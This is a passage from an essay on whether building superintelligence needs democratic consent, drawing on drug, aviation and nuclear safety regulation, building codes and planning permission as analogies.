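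A customer can consent only for herself. A woman who asks a chatbot to plan her holiday may accept the risk that it will book the wrong hotel, but she has no authority to accept a risk of catastrophe for her neighbour, or for the roughly seven billion people who do not use ChatGPT. She also has not agreed to whatever the company does next. Similarly, someone who buys a company's weedkiller has not agreed to let it develop nerve gas, even if her money helps to pay for the research.

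A user's consent to a chatbot may not be entirely free. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* gives the example of smartphones. A person who gives hers up to protect her privacy becomes harder for her community to reach. An office worker who expects to fall behind her colleagues if she avoids AI is in a similar position. Her use of AI shows that she prefers using it to being the only one who doesn't, but she might still prefer that nobody had it.

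Companies can also point to their public consultations. In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment in which members of the public helped to draft principles for a language model. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, notes that the resulting document emphasized objectivity and accessibility more than the company's own. He credits Anthropic with being serious and open about its principles, but argues that "transparency, however, is not the same as democratic authorization", and that public institutions should have the authority to govern AI. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a fierce attack on the companies, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were not involved, he would be asking why these people "get to decide what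 happens to me". According to Truthdig, OpenAI never created such a board.

The companies can make a better argument by appealing to legislatures. Congress has the power to stop AI development in the United States, and its members know about the technology, but they have not stopped it. Since citizens elect Congress to make such decisions, perhaps its inaction counts as their agreement.

A legislature may fail to act for many reasons, though. Suppose that 40 of 100 legislators want to require AI developers to have a licence, 35 want to make them liable for more kinds of harm, and 25 want no new law. If each of the first two groups would rather have no law than the other's bill, neither bill passes, although 75 of the 100 want a restriction.

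*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden the states' own AI laws. A safety group criticised an earlier House draft, by one Democrat and one Republican, for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A senator who wanted to block unsafe models might still vote against a bill that overrode her own state's laws. If the bill then failed, it would be odd to count her vote as consent to unsafe models.

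Treating inaction as consent also proves too much. On that reasoning the public consented to every hazard in history until the day a legislature outlawed it. A law that overrode the states and put nothing in their place would be different, because elected representatives would have voted, knowingly, to let development continue. It would be much better evidence of democratic consent than silence, at least for the United States. (Whether one country's legislature can consent for people elsewhere is a separate problem.)

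A more careful version of the argument from silence relies on Wong's point about representative democracy. Citizens may have consented to a whole legal system, including its rule that companies can act without permission until the legislature says otherwise. That seems largely right, and it means that AI companies are not usurping anything when they train a model within the law. But the same system lets the legislature change the rule, so this consent gives companies no claim that the rule must stay as it is.

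### What the state may do in the meantime

In a free society, people may do whatever the law does not forbid. If inventors needed the public's approval before trying anything new, many good ideas would never be tried because voters were busy or unimaginative. Premise 4 seems to reverse this presumption by letting the state restrict a technology merely because nobody has yet approved it.

Dean Ball, the critic of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, defends the usual presumption. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he said that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to impulses that come from the people. Ball does not think AI is harmless, and he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but he worries that early rules are hard to undo and may aim at the wrong danger. For example, legislators who feared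 rogue AI might make it harder to release models openly, and so help a few companies become far too powerful. Open models might also turn out to be a terrible idea, and Ball says that nobody knows enough yet to tell.

His principle is more compatible with premise 4 than it sounds, because a government that reacts to the public's impulses would have to react if the public wanted to stop. Ball also allows exceptions. He accepts that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and he thinks government is best placed to address them. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. A year later, impressed by what newer models could do, he supported its successor, SB 53. He and the defenders of premise 4 therefore disagree mostly about how much evidence of danger a state needs before it takes a large step, and about which mistakes would be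 hardest to reverse.

Ball is surely right that regulation can lock a society into a bad arrangement, but building the technology can too. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AGI governs better than people do, there will be strong pressure to let it administer schools, agencies and courts, and eventually set society's priorities. They say the public is already making this choice "passively, by default".

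Whether developers need permission by default matters most when legislators cannot agree. In the legislature of 100, deadlock lets developers carry on because they need no permission. If they needed a vote in favour, the same deadlock would stop them, against the wishes of the 25 members who wanted no new law and the 40 who were willing to let development continue under licence. Neither default is neutral, and requiring approval also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to discover.

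Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a rule for new technologies in general, but it is reasonable where a mistake could be both grave and irreversible. Even there, the premise is only that the state *may* restrict the technology, and the restriction also needs democratic authority. A ban passed by a legislature has that authority. An official who halted a project on his own initiative because the public had never approved it would be deciding for everyone without asking them, much as the companies do.

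### The three roles of consent

People who call for democratic consent can mean at least three things. Consent may be a *necessary condition*, so a project must not go ahead without it. It may be a *sufficient permission*, so a project that has it may go ahead whatever else is wrong with it. Or it may be *evidence* of which risks and benefits people find acceptable, for a regulator or legislature to weigh along with other evidence.

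Suppose that the city of a million votes on the chemical plant, and that 55% are against it and 45% in favour.

If consent is a necessary condition, the plant must not open without it, however good its valves are. This can be hard to accept in an emergency, for example if the plant would make the only vaccine against a spreading epidemic. Discussing solar geoengineering in *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that consent can be overridden. If they are right, consent is better understood as a strong presumption than as a strict condition.

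If consent is sufficient but not necessary for permission, the vote against the plant does not settle whether it may go ahead, because the operator could still rely on a safety licence. Similarly, if a staff car park accepts either a ticket or a staff pass, a driver without a ticket may still have a right to park.

If the vote is evidence of what the city finds acceptable, its meaning depends on the margin and on why people voted as they did. A regulator could discount fears of a leak that engineers had already made impossible, but not an objection that all the profits would go elsewhere. The plant would have won if 50,001 people had changed sides, so 55 to 45 is much weaker evidence than 90 to 10 would be. If majority approval is instead a necessary condition for building the plant, the margin makes no difference.

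Now suppose voters approve the plant by 55 to 45. If consent is a necessary condition, the operator has met it but still has to satisfy the safety regulator. If the vote is evidence, it shows that most voters think the jobs are worth the danger as they understand it, but not how often the valves fail.

Treating the vote as sufficient permission is the least plausible of the three. If the plant's true risk were one in 10,000 per resident per year, it would kill about a hundred people a year on average, and about 45 of them would be opponents of the plant if opponents were as exposed as everyone else. It is hard to see how winning a vote could entitle a majority to impose that risk, though it can reasonably ask a minority to put up with faster traffic. Wong cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who points out that consent cannot normally justify some things, such as slavery. Wong adds that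 some form of consent may be necessary for a legitimate decision even when it is not enough.

The four-premise argument holds only if a project requires public consent, or if there is at least a strong presumption that it does. Consent need not be sufficient, so a person can accept the argument and still oppose a dangerous project that the public has approved.

A vote for the plant is easier for the losing side to accept because the city can vote again and close the plant if enough residents change their minds. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) treats the power to revoke consent as part of democratic legitimacy, and argues that the public must be able to raise problems with AI systems after companies have released them. A public that approved superintelligence by 55 to 45 might not get a second vote. If people had handed over their institutions in the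 way that Lazar and Pascal fear, or had lost control of the system altogether, later majorities could not reverse the decision.

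## How product-safety regulation justifies a restriction

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve or reject a medicine regardless of how many people want it. Safety regulators have this power because buyers cannot see the defects in many dangerous products, these products can also hurt people who didn't buy them, and compensation after a disaster may come too late or exceed everything the firm owns.

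### Acting before the sale

Buyers cannot judge medicines by trial and error. A patient cannot tell whether a syrup cured their cough or whether a painkiller caused their heart attack.

Buyers' ignorance does not by itself justify a ban, because the state could instead make companies print the dangers on the packet and let customers choose. Defenders of prior approval can answer that somebody has to run trials to find those dangers, and that a company has little reason to pay for a trial that might hurt sales of its own product. That is a good reason to require trials, but a weaker one to forbid the sale of a drug once the results are in, because a patient who understands them and still wants the drug can object that the state is protecting him from his own decision.

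Buyers cannot object that a restriction only protects them from themselves when the product also endangers other people. An aircraft can crash into a house whose owner never flies, and opioid painkillers can kill people who take them from someone else's bathroom cabinet. The product's price does not reflect the danger to these people.

Liability gives firms only a weak reason to prevent damage they could never pay for. Suppose a firm worth $100 million runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a $10 billion disaster, and could remove the risk for $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But the firm can lose only the $100 million it owns, so its own expected loss is $100,000, and it saves money by doing nothing. If the victims have only an even chance of winning in court, its expected loss falls to $50,000.

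In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) showed that liability falls short for both of these reasons, and that regulation also falls short in his model because the regulator does not know enough about the risks. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, added administrative costs to the comparison. A regulator has to examine every firm, while a court examines only those whose products have hurt someone. The economic case for prior approval is therefore strongest where the harm could be huge or hard to trace, and it hardly applies where the harm is small and easy to trace.

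### Drugs

A company with a new drug usually tests it on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then perhaps a few hundred patients, and finally hundreds or thousands. It sends the results to the FDA, which by law may approve the drug only if it is safe and effective. Any drug can have adverse effects, so "safe" cannot mean harmless. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that the company must show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

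FDA reviewers judge each drug's risks without a general numerical limit. They consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how uncertain the evidence is and whether a warning or a lower dose would reduce the danger. They might accept a cancer drug that makes most patients very ill but reject a headache pill that does the same. They are also stricter about preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy.

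The reviewers judge whether a drug is acceptable for its intended patients as a group. The FDA says it may refuse a drug "even if some patients might be willing to accept such risks", for example when the benefits are modest and nobody can predict who will suffer irreversible harm. If the company can identify the patients most likely to benefit, the FDA may approve the drug only for them.

Drug trials leave much uncertainty about rare side effects. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 5% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 patients. One that affects one in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing, yet it would harm about 1,000 people if ten million took the drug. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval and can require further studies.

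The best-known success of American drug regulation is keeping thalidomide off the market. The drug was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. The law then let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. She thought the safety data were poor, noticed British reports of nerve damage, and asked for evidence that the drug would not harm a fetus, though she did not know that it caused birth defects. The company was still trying to satisfy her in November 1961, when doctors linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs and the German manufacturer withdrew it.

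Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies, mostly in West Germany, Britain and other countries that had allowed its sale. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. The drug reached Americans despite Kelsey because the company had given samples to more than a thousand doctors as part of a loosely supervised "trial", and some families had bought it abroad. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for trials, abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. (The proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was a perfectly good sedative.)

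### Aircraft

A manufacturer cannot prove by test flights alone that a failure would happen only once in a billion flight hours, because a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long. Engineers therefore analyse the design, following steps set out in the Federal Aviation Administration's guide *System Design and Analysis* (2024). They list what each system does and rate how severely its failure would affect the aircraft. Failures with more severe effects must be less likely.

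| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

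The engineers then work out which combinations of faults could produce each serious effect and how likely each combination is. They also check that faults they have treated as independent are independent, since one burst tyre might cut two hydraulic lines. With narrow exceptions, no single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the engineers think it is. Finally, they assess the systems together, because two faults in different systems can be harmless alone but dangerous together.

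The one-in-a-billion limit dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They wanted Concorde to have fewer than one such accident per ten million hours. Checking every possible fault against that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each an equal share of the total, or one failure per billion flight hours.

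The figure therefore applies to one type of failure, and an aircraft with 100 such types, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure every ten million hours on average. The FAA says that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate. A binding regulation, which the agency revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The one-in-a-billion figure is guidance on what those words mean, not law, and a manufacturer may propose another way of complying. Meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

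Justifying a restriction this way depends on rating the severity of a failure correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty reading from one sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated a malfunction of that software in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to have applicants document how long pilots would take to respond.

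### Reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history by Hossein Nourbakhsh. In the early years, engineers designed reactors to withstand a list of severe accidents and added backup systems, but did not estimate the remaining risk. A 1975 government study showed how to calculate that risk.

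An analyst starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators all fail in one of every 1,000 such losses, and in a tenth of those cases nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. Multiplied together, these give a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of core damage by this route. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, the chance of a large release of radioactive material is one in a million per year. The analyst repeats this for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and every other initial event identified, then adds up the results, so the total leaves out any accident that nobody has thought of.

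The best-known target is that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A hundred reactors that each just met this target would have about one such accident a century. The figure has never been a legal requirement. The commissioners adopted it on a trial basis in 1983, left it out of their final policy in 1986, and in 1990 called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" that the staff should not impose on plants. In 2000 they rejected a proposal to make it a fundamental goal, according to an NRC transcript.

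The 1986 policy instead adopted two limits on the risk of death. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the first limit is one in two million per year.

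These limits are a policy that the NRC uses to judge its regulations as a whole. To get a licence, a plant has to comply with the regulations themselves, and the NRC presumes that a compliant plant is adequately safe. The policy statement also proposed that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1993 the staff stopped trying to define "large" after finding that any definition would make this guideline far stricter than the limits on deaths.

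In 2019, Congress ordered a new licensing system for advanced reactors, and the NRC finished it early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The system is optional and took effect in April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It gives risk analysis a much larger role, but the binding text still sets no numerical risk limit. For accidents outside the basic design cases, it requires risk objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", according to *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Applicants propose these objectives themselves, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*.

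### Who has to prove what

All three systems place the burden of proof on the applicant. Kelsey needed to show only that the company had not established thalidomide's safety, not that the drug was dangerous. Regulators often call the applicant's side a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The burden can stay on the applicant even when a regulator makes the evidence easier to supply. In October 2026 the NRC let companies rely on tests of demonstration reactors that the energy and war departments had run. Applicants must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

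For most other products, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict them. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned nearly all products containing asbestos, by then well known to cause cancer. Two years later a federal court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. Asbestos manufacturers would have struggled to win approval under a system that required them to prove their products safe.

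People who favour putting the burden on developers often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, which has weaker and stronger forms. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This allows a state to act on incomplete evidence but does not assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and activists wrote in 1998, goes further and places that burden on whoever proposes the activity.

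The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids everything, because refusing a technology also creates risks. A country that rejects a nuclear reactor, for example, may burn more coal, which hasn't been proved safe either. This objection largely doesn't apply to prior approval if applicants can meet the standard. The FDA and the NRC don't require proof that nothing will go wrong. The FDA approves drugs that it knows will harm some patients, and the NRC accepts a small chance of a meltdown.

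### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous product or by rejecting one that would have saved lives. Suppose a drug will save 1,000 lives a year if it works but cause 4,000 deaths a year if it has a hidden flaw, and another year of trials would show which. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, selling the drug during that year would on average save 900 lives and cause 400 deaths, so waiting would lead to 500 more deaths. If the chance is 30%, selling it would save 700 lives and cause 1,200 deaths, so waiting would lead to 500 fewer. The break-even point is 20%. Requiring near-certainty of safety would therefore wrongly delay the drug at a 10% risk, and requiring proof of danger would wrongly allow it at 30%.

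Regulators sometimes approve products that turn out to be harmful. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

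The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably reducing the share that were ineffective. His figures may exaggerate the law's effect, because drug companies were also becoming less productive in Britain, which had not passed the same law. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law under which companies pay fees that fund more reviewers. They estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken at most 56,000. The second figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. The study is good evidence that slow reviews kill people, but it does not show that the FDA demands too much proof, because the fees were meant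 to speed up reviews and did not change the legal standard.

Regulators have a personal reason to lean towards refusal. The victims of a bad approval can be identified and can sue, while a patient who dies waiting for a drug seldom knows that it would have helped. Kelsey received a medal from President Kennedy for keeping thalidomide off the American market, but a reviewer who approved a good drug six months early would probably not receive one. AIDS patients were an exception because they knew which drugs they were waiting for, and in 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand them.

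Heavy caution is easier to defend when a mistake cannot be undone. The calculation above assumes that doctors would notice the flaw within a year and stop prescribing the drug. Vioxx took five years to be withdrawn, but the withdrawal ended the harm. A reactor accident can make land uninhabitable for decades, even if the plant is shut down afterwards.

### Who chooses the acceptable level of risk

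Voters take part in safety regulation indirectly. Congress passed the drug law and the Atomic Energy Act once, in general terms, and experts apply them to each product. The advantage is that an unpopular company gets the same hearing as any other, and no company has to win a public campaign to sell a heart drug. The public has given a form of democratic consent to the standard and the procedure for applying it, but not to any particular drug or reactor.

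But Congress left much of the standard out of the statutes. It wrote "safe" and "adequate protection", and officials decided how much danger those words allow. The NRC history describes setting the criteria for reactor safety as a "predominantly social and political task". The agency's scientific advisers made several such choices in a trial proposal of 1980. They treated a prompt death as five times as bad as a death from cancer many years later, and suggested spending up to $5 million to prevent the first and $1 million to prevent the second. They also raised the number of prompt deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that one accident killing 1,000 people would count as much as nearly 4,000 separate deaths. Someone who thinks deaths in one accident are no worse than the same number of separate deaths would set the power at 1, and no experiment could show either choice to be wrong.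 The commissioners also made a value judgement when they dropped this weighting.

A current dispute over radiation safety involves both science and values. For about 50 years, American nuclear plants and hospitals have had to keep radiation doses below the legal limits and "as low as reasonably achievable". In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider this rule as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. In July 2026, the NRC proposed dropping it, estimating that industry would save about $9.5 million a year. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the dose limits for the public and for workers would stay. The NRC's chairman denied lowering standards. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the agency was still preparing the change a month after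 proposing it.

The NRC argues in part that the old rule rests on the doubtful assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds a little to the risk of cancer. Scientists can investigate that assumption, but even if they confirmed it, somebody would still have to decide how much money a slightly lower risk is worth. Winning an election gives a president some authority to decide that, but voters chose him for many reasons, and Congress had given the job to a commission partly to keep such decisions out of day-to-day politics.

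Legislatures can set the acceptable level of risk themselves. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The ban had clear democratic authority, but it became less workable as chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, and in 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from it. It might be better for experts to propose a number and explain the values behind it, and for legislators to vote on it and revisit it every few years. That would keep politicians out of individual approvals and give the number more public authority than it would have in an agency's guidance.

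Legislators would also have to decide which harms to count. The 1986 reactor goals cover only deaths. The NRC considered including the loss of farmland, burial grounds and national monuments, but its staff advised against counting more than their economic value because their other value was too hard to measure. The goals also leave out the risk of never being able to return home, which some residents may fear more than cancer.

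## What building codes show, and how they differ from planning permission

In American towns, specialists draft the *building code*, a set of technical rules that every building must meet, and elected representatives vote it into law. Writers on software and AI often cite building codes as a model, because hardly anyone regards a fire-safety rule as an attack on architecture. But a town can also keep out a safe building by refusing *planning permission*, its approval for a particular building in a particular place.

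### From model code to certificate

Most American towns base their building code on a *model code*, which a private non-profit body writes but can't enforce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025). The best-known set of model codes comes from the International Code Council, which revises it every three years. Anyone may propose a change. A committee of officials, building users and producers votes on the proposal, the public comments, and government officials cast almost all the final votes. An insulation manufacturer can therefore lobby for a rule that favours its product but can't vote on it in the final round. According to NIST, the federal standards agency, the committees that write the underlying technical standards must also balance the interests involved so that no single group dominates.

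The *International Building Code* has no legal force until a state or council adopts it, and its opening line has a blank for the name of the place that does. Legislators can also amend the code before adopting it, and some have removed parts of the flood rules.

An owner who wants to build then applies for a permit and submits drawings, which a registered architect or engineer must often prepare. An official checks them against the code and must give written reasons for any rejection. Inspectors visit during construction, before plaster hides the wiring and joints. Finally, the official issues a certificate of occupancy. In South Prairie, a small town in Washington State, *Section 111* of the local code generally bars anyone from using a new building without one. Very small projects skip most of these steps. The model code requires no permit for a garden shed of up to 120 square feet, though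 the shed must still comply with the code.

Some of the rules are *prescriptive*, which means they state how to build. They might set the thickness of a wall or the widest gap between its wooden studs. *Performance* rules state what the finished structure must do, such as resist fire for two hours. An inspector can check a wall's thickness with a tape measure. To check its fire rating, a laboratory builds a sample against a furnace and heats it on a fixed schedule, which in the usual American test reaches about 540°C after five minutes and 1,010°C after two hours. The wall fails if flames get through or its far side gets too hot.

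Prescriptive rules are easy to enforce, but they can forbid a thinner wall made of a better material. A performance rule would allow that wall if it passed the furnace test, but this works only if the test predicts what would happen in a real fire. The same choice arises for AI. The California safety bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Those figures are almost as easy to check as a wall's thickness, but they are a poor measure of what a model can do. As computing gets cheaper, an equally dangerous model could cost less than $100 million to train.

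### The strongest case for the comparison

Even people who dislike regulation can accept a rule that makes a man put firebreaks in a house he builds on his own land with his own money, because the rule protects people other than him. If he leaves them out to save on materials and the house catches fire, the flames can spread to neighbours who had no part in the decision. The house may also outlast him by a century, and the families who live there later will not be able to see whether there is a firebreak behind the plaster. If it burns down in 60 years, they can hardly sue him.

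The rule also doesn't require proof that this particular house would have burned, or imply that the builder is malicious or that houses in general are dangerous. Kolt (2024) observes that civil engineers don't regard "safe bridges" as a special kind of bridge, because making a bridge safe is part of building it. He contrasts this with the AI industry, which he says overwhelmingly puts capabilities ahead of safety. An AI company that spends its investors' money on a system that could harm millions of outsiders is in much the same position as the man with the house, but has a weaker claim to be left alone.

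Building codes reduce losses, but not always by a large amount. The Congressional Research Service cites a federal study of 18.1 million American buildings from 2000 to 2016. About half followed recent model codes, and the study estimated that these would avoid about $1.6 billion a year in losses from floods, hurricanes and earthquakes. That is roughly $175 a year for each of these buildings, without counting lives saved or subtracting the extra cost of construction.

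However, the building-code analogy supports conditions on building superintelligence, and it supports a prohibition only while nobody can meet those conditions. Someone who would oppose superintelligence even if it were safe needs a different argument, and planning permission is a better analogy for that.

### Building as of right

An official who dislikes a proposed house must still approve it if it meets the code. In Snohomish County, also in Washington State, *Action on applications* requires that an official who is satisfied that the plans conform to the law "shall issue a permit as soon as practicable". The *California Code of Regulations* calls this kind of decision *ministerial*, meaning that the official applies fixed standards and uses no personal judgement about whether the project is wise. Its other examples are dog licences and marriage licences.

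Planning permission leaves much more room for judgement than building codes do. Since the Town and Country Planning Act of 1947, almost any new building in England has needed it, and elected councillors usually decide the controversial cases. They can turn down a block of flats because it would be ugly, shade its neighbours or fill the road with cars, even if it meets every safety requirement.

Some American cities have gone further and put the question to voters. In the 1970s a developer wanted to build a high-rise apartment block in Eastlake, Ohio. The city council agreed to rezone the land, but the city's charter also required 55% of voters to approve any such change, and fewer did. The developer argued that putting the use of its property to a vote was unconstitutional, but in 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled for the city.

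The permit for a compliant house resembles a product-safety approval, although drug regulators have more room for judgement than building officials. The Eastlake vote resembles democratic consent, because the residents did not have to show that the tower was dangerous, and no engineer could have overruled them by showing that it was safe. Most new buildings have to pass both kinds of test, and a council's permission to build does not excuse a developer from installing fire exits.

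Planning systems are less democratic than the Eastlake case suggests. An English council can lawfully refuse a building only for a planning reason, such as traffic, and not just because a thousand people signed a petition. A developer who thinks the reason is weak can appeal to a government inspector. American zoning laws often settle in advance what an owner may build on a plot, so a house of the permitted size and use needs no further public decision. In those places the public consents when the zoning map is adopted, much as it did when Congress passed the drug laws.

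The line between building codes and planning permission also depends on how precise the rules are. In *Protecting Our Water and Environmental etc. v. County of Stanislaus* (2020), a California court held that a county could not class all of its permits for new wells as ministerial, a label that had spared them environmental review. One of the county's standards required an adequate distance between a well and any source of contamination, and an official had to decide what was adequate. A vague safety rule can therefore give officials discretion over permits that builders would otherwise have a right to. An AI code that required "adequate" control, with no agreed test for it, would do the same, and the official who applied it would have much of a planning committee's power without having been elected.

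Communities are already using planning powers to restrict AI's physical infrastructure. Hendrix (2026) reported that several American jurisdictions had paused new data centres, and that on July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium on the largest ones. Many of the pauses are meant to allow time to study the effects on electricity, water and the local economy. Those effects are good reasons for a town to refuse a data centre, but a refusal does little about dangers from the models themselves, because a company can train the same model in the next state and it would be just as dangerous to New Yorkers.

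### Who bears the cost of a refusal

When neighbours stop a housing project, the people who would have lived in it usually have no vote, because they don't yet live in the area. Many will never know it was proposed. Suppose a block of 40 flats would deprive each of 100 nearby households of light and quiet worth £5,000 to them, and would be worth £30,000 to each of the 40 households that moved in. The neighbours would lose £500,000 and the newcomers would gain £1.2 million. If only the neighbours vote, they will reject the flats, even though the newcomers could in principle pay them £600,000, which would leave both groups better off.

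Economists have found that refusals of this kind raise house prices. Hilber and Vermeulen's *The Impact of Supply Constraints on House Prices in England* (2016) compared local authorities by the share of large housing projects they refused. It estimated that house prices in 2008 would have been about 35% lower if England had had no such regulatory constraints. This is an extreme comparison, since no country lets people build whatever they like. The paper also estimated that prices in the South East would have been about a quarter lower if its councils had been as permissive as those in the North East. Neither figure counts what residents gain from quiet streets and open fields, so the study is better evidence that refusals raise prices for buyers than of how many refusals were mistakes.

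Public hearings can also misrepresent the people who do live nearby. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick read the minutes of planning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. About 63% of the comments on new housing opposed it and 15% supported it, and the speakers were older and much more likely to own their homes than other voters. Yet in 2010, 58% of voters across Massachusetts voted to keep a law that lets developers of affordable housing get around local zoning. The electorate as a whole was evidently more supportive of new housing than the people who spoke at the meetings.

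Safety codes can also make housing more expensive for people who never had a say. The American model code generally requires a second staircase in apartment blocks of more than three storeys, while many European countries allow taller blocks with one. The extra staircase takes up space that could have been used for bedrooms. But a developer can at least calculate the cost of a staircase and pay it, whereas one seeking planning permission may spend years on a design without knowing whether anything would satisfy the objectors.

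These studies give supporters of democratic consent a reason to consult more than the loudest opponents, and to count what people elsewhere would lose. They are a weaker argument against requiring consent to a catastrophic risk. The £600,000 bargain works because most neighbours would accept payment for losing light and quiet, but it would not work if the flats had some chance of killing everyone on the street.

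### Codes that followed disasters

Londoners knew that wooden houses were a fire hazard long before the Great Fire of 1666. Royal proclamations had required brick fronts for decades, but builders had largely ignored them. After the fire destroyed about 13,000 houses, Parliament passed an act in 1667 that required brick or stone. The act set the number of storeys and the wall thickness for each of four classes of new house, and the City appointed surveyors to enforce it. The act contained little new science, but people could now see the ruins, and the whole centre had to be rebuilt at once.

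It took several disasters to produce adequate safety rules for American steamboats. In April 1838 the four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Within months, Congress required owners to have their boats inspected, but the act did not define a safe boiler and required only "suitable" lifeboats. Local judges chose the inspectors, who each applied their own standard. When the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson in July 1852, it was carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died.

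Thirty-three days later Congress passed a much more specific law. It listed the materials a boiler could be made of, required inspectors to test each boiler with water under pressure, set the number of lifeboats and required engineers to hold a licence. Even so, in 1865 the *Sultana* left port on the Mississippi with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, far above its capacity. A boiler explosion killed an estimated 1,700 or more. By then the main problem was that local officials did not enforce the law, and in 1871 Congress created a national inspection service.

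Boilers on land had a similar history. In 1905 one exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Two years later the state issued legal rules for building boilers. Other states wrote rules that conflicted with them, so a boiler legal in one state could be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which had a century of explosions to learn from, then drew up a single code that states could adopt, in an edition dated 1914.

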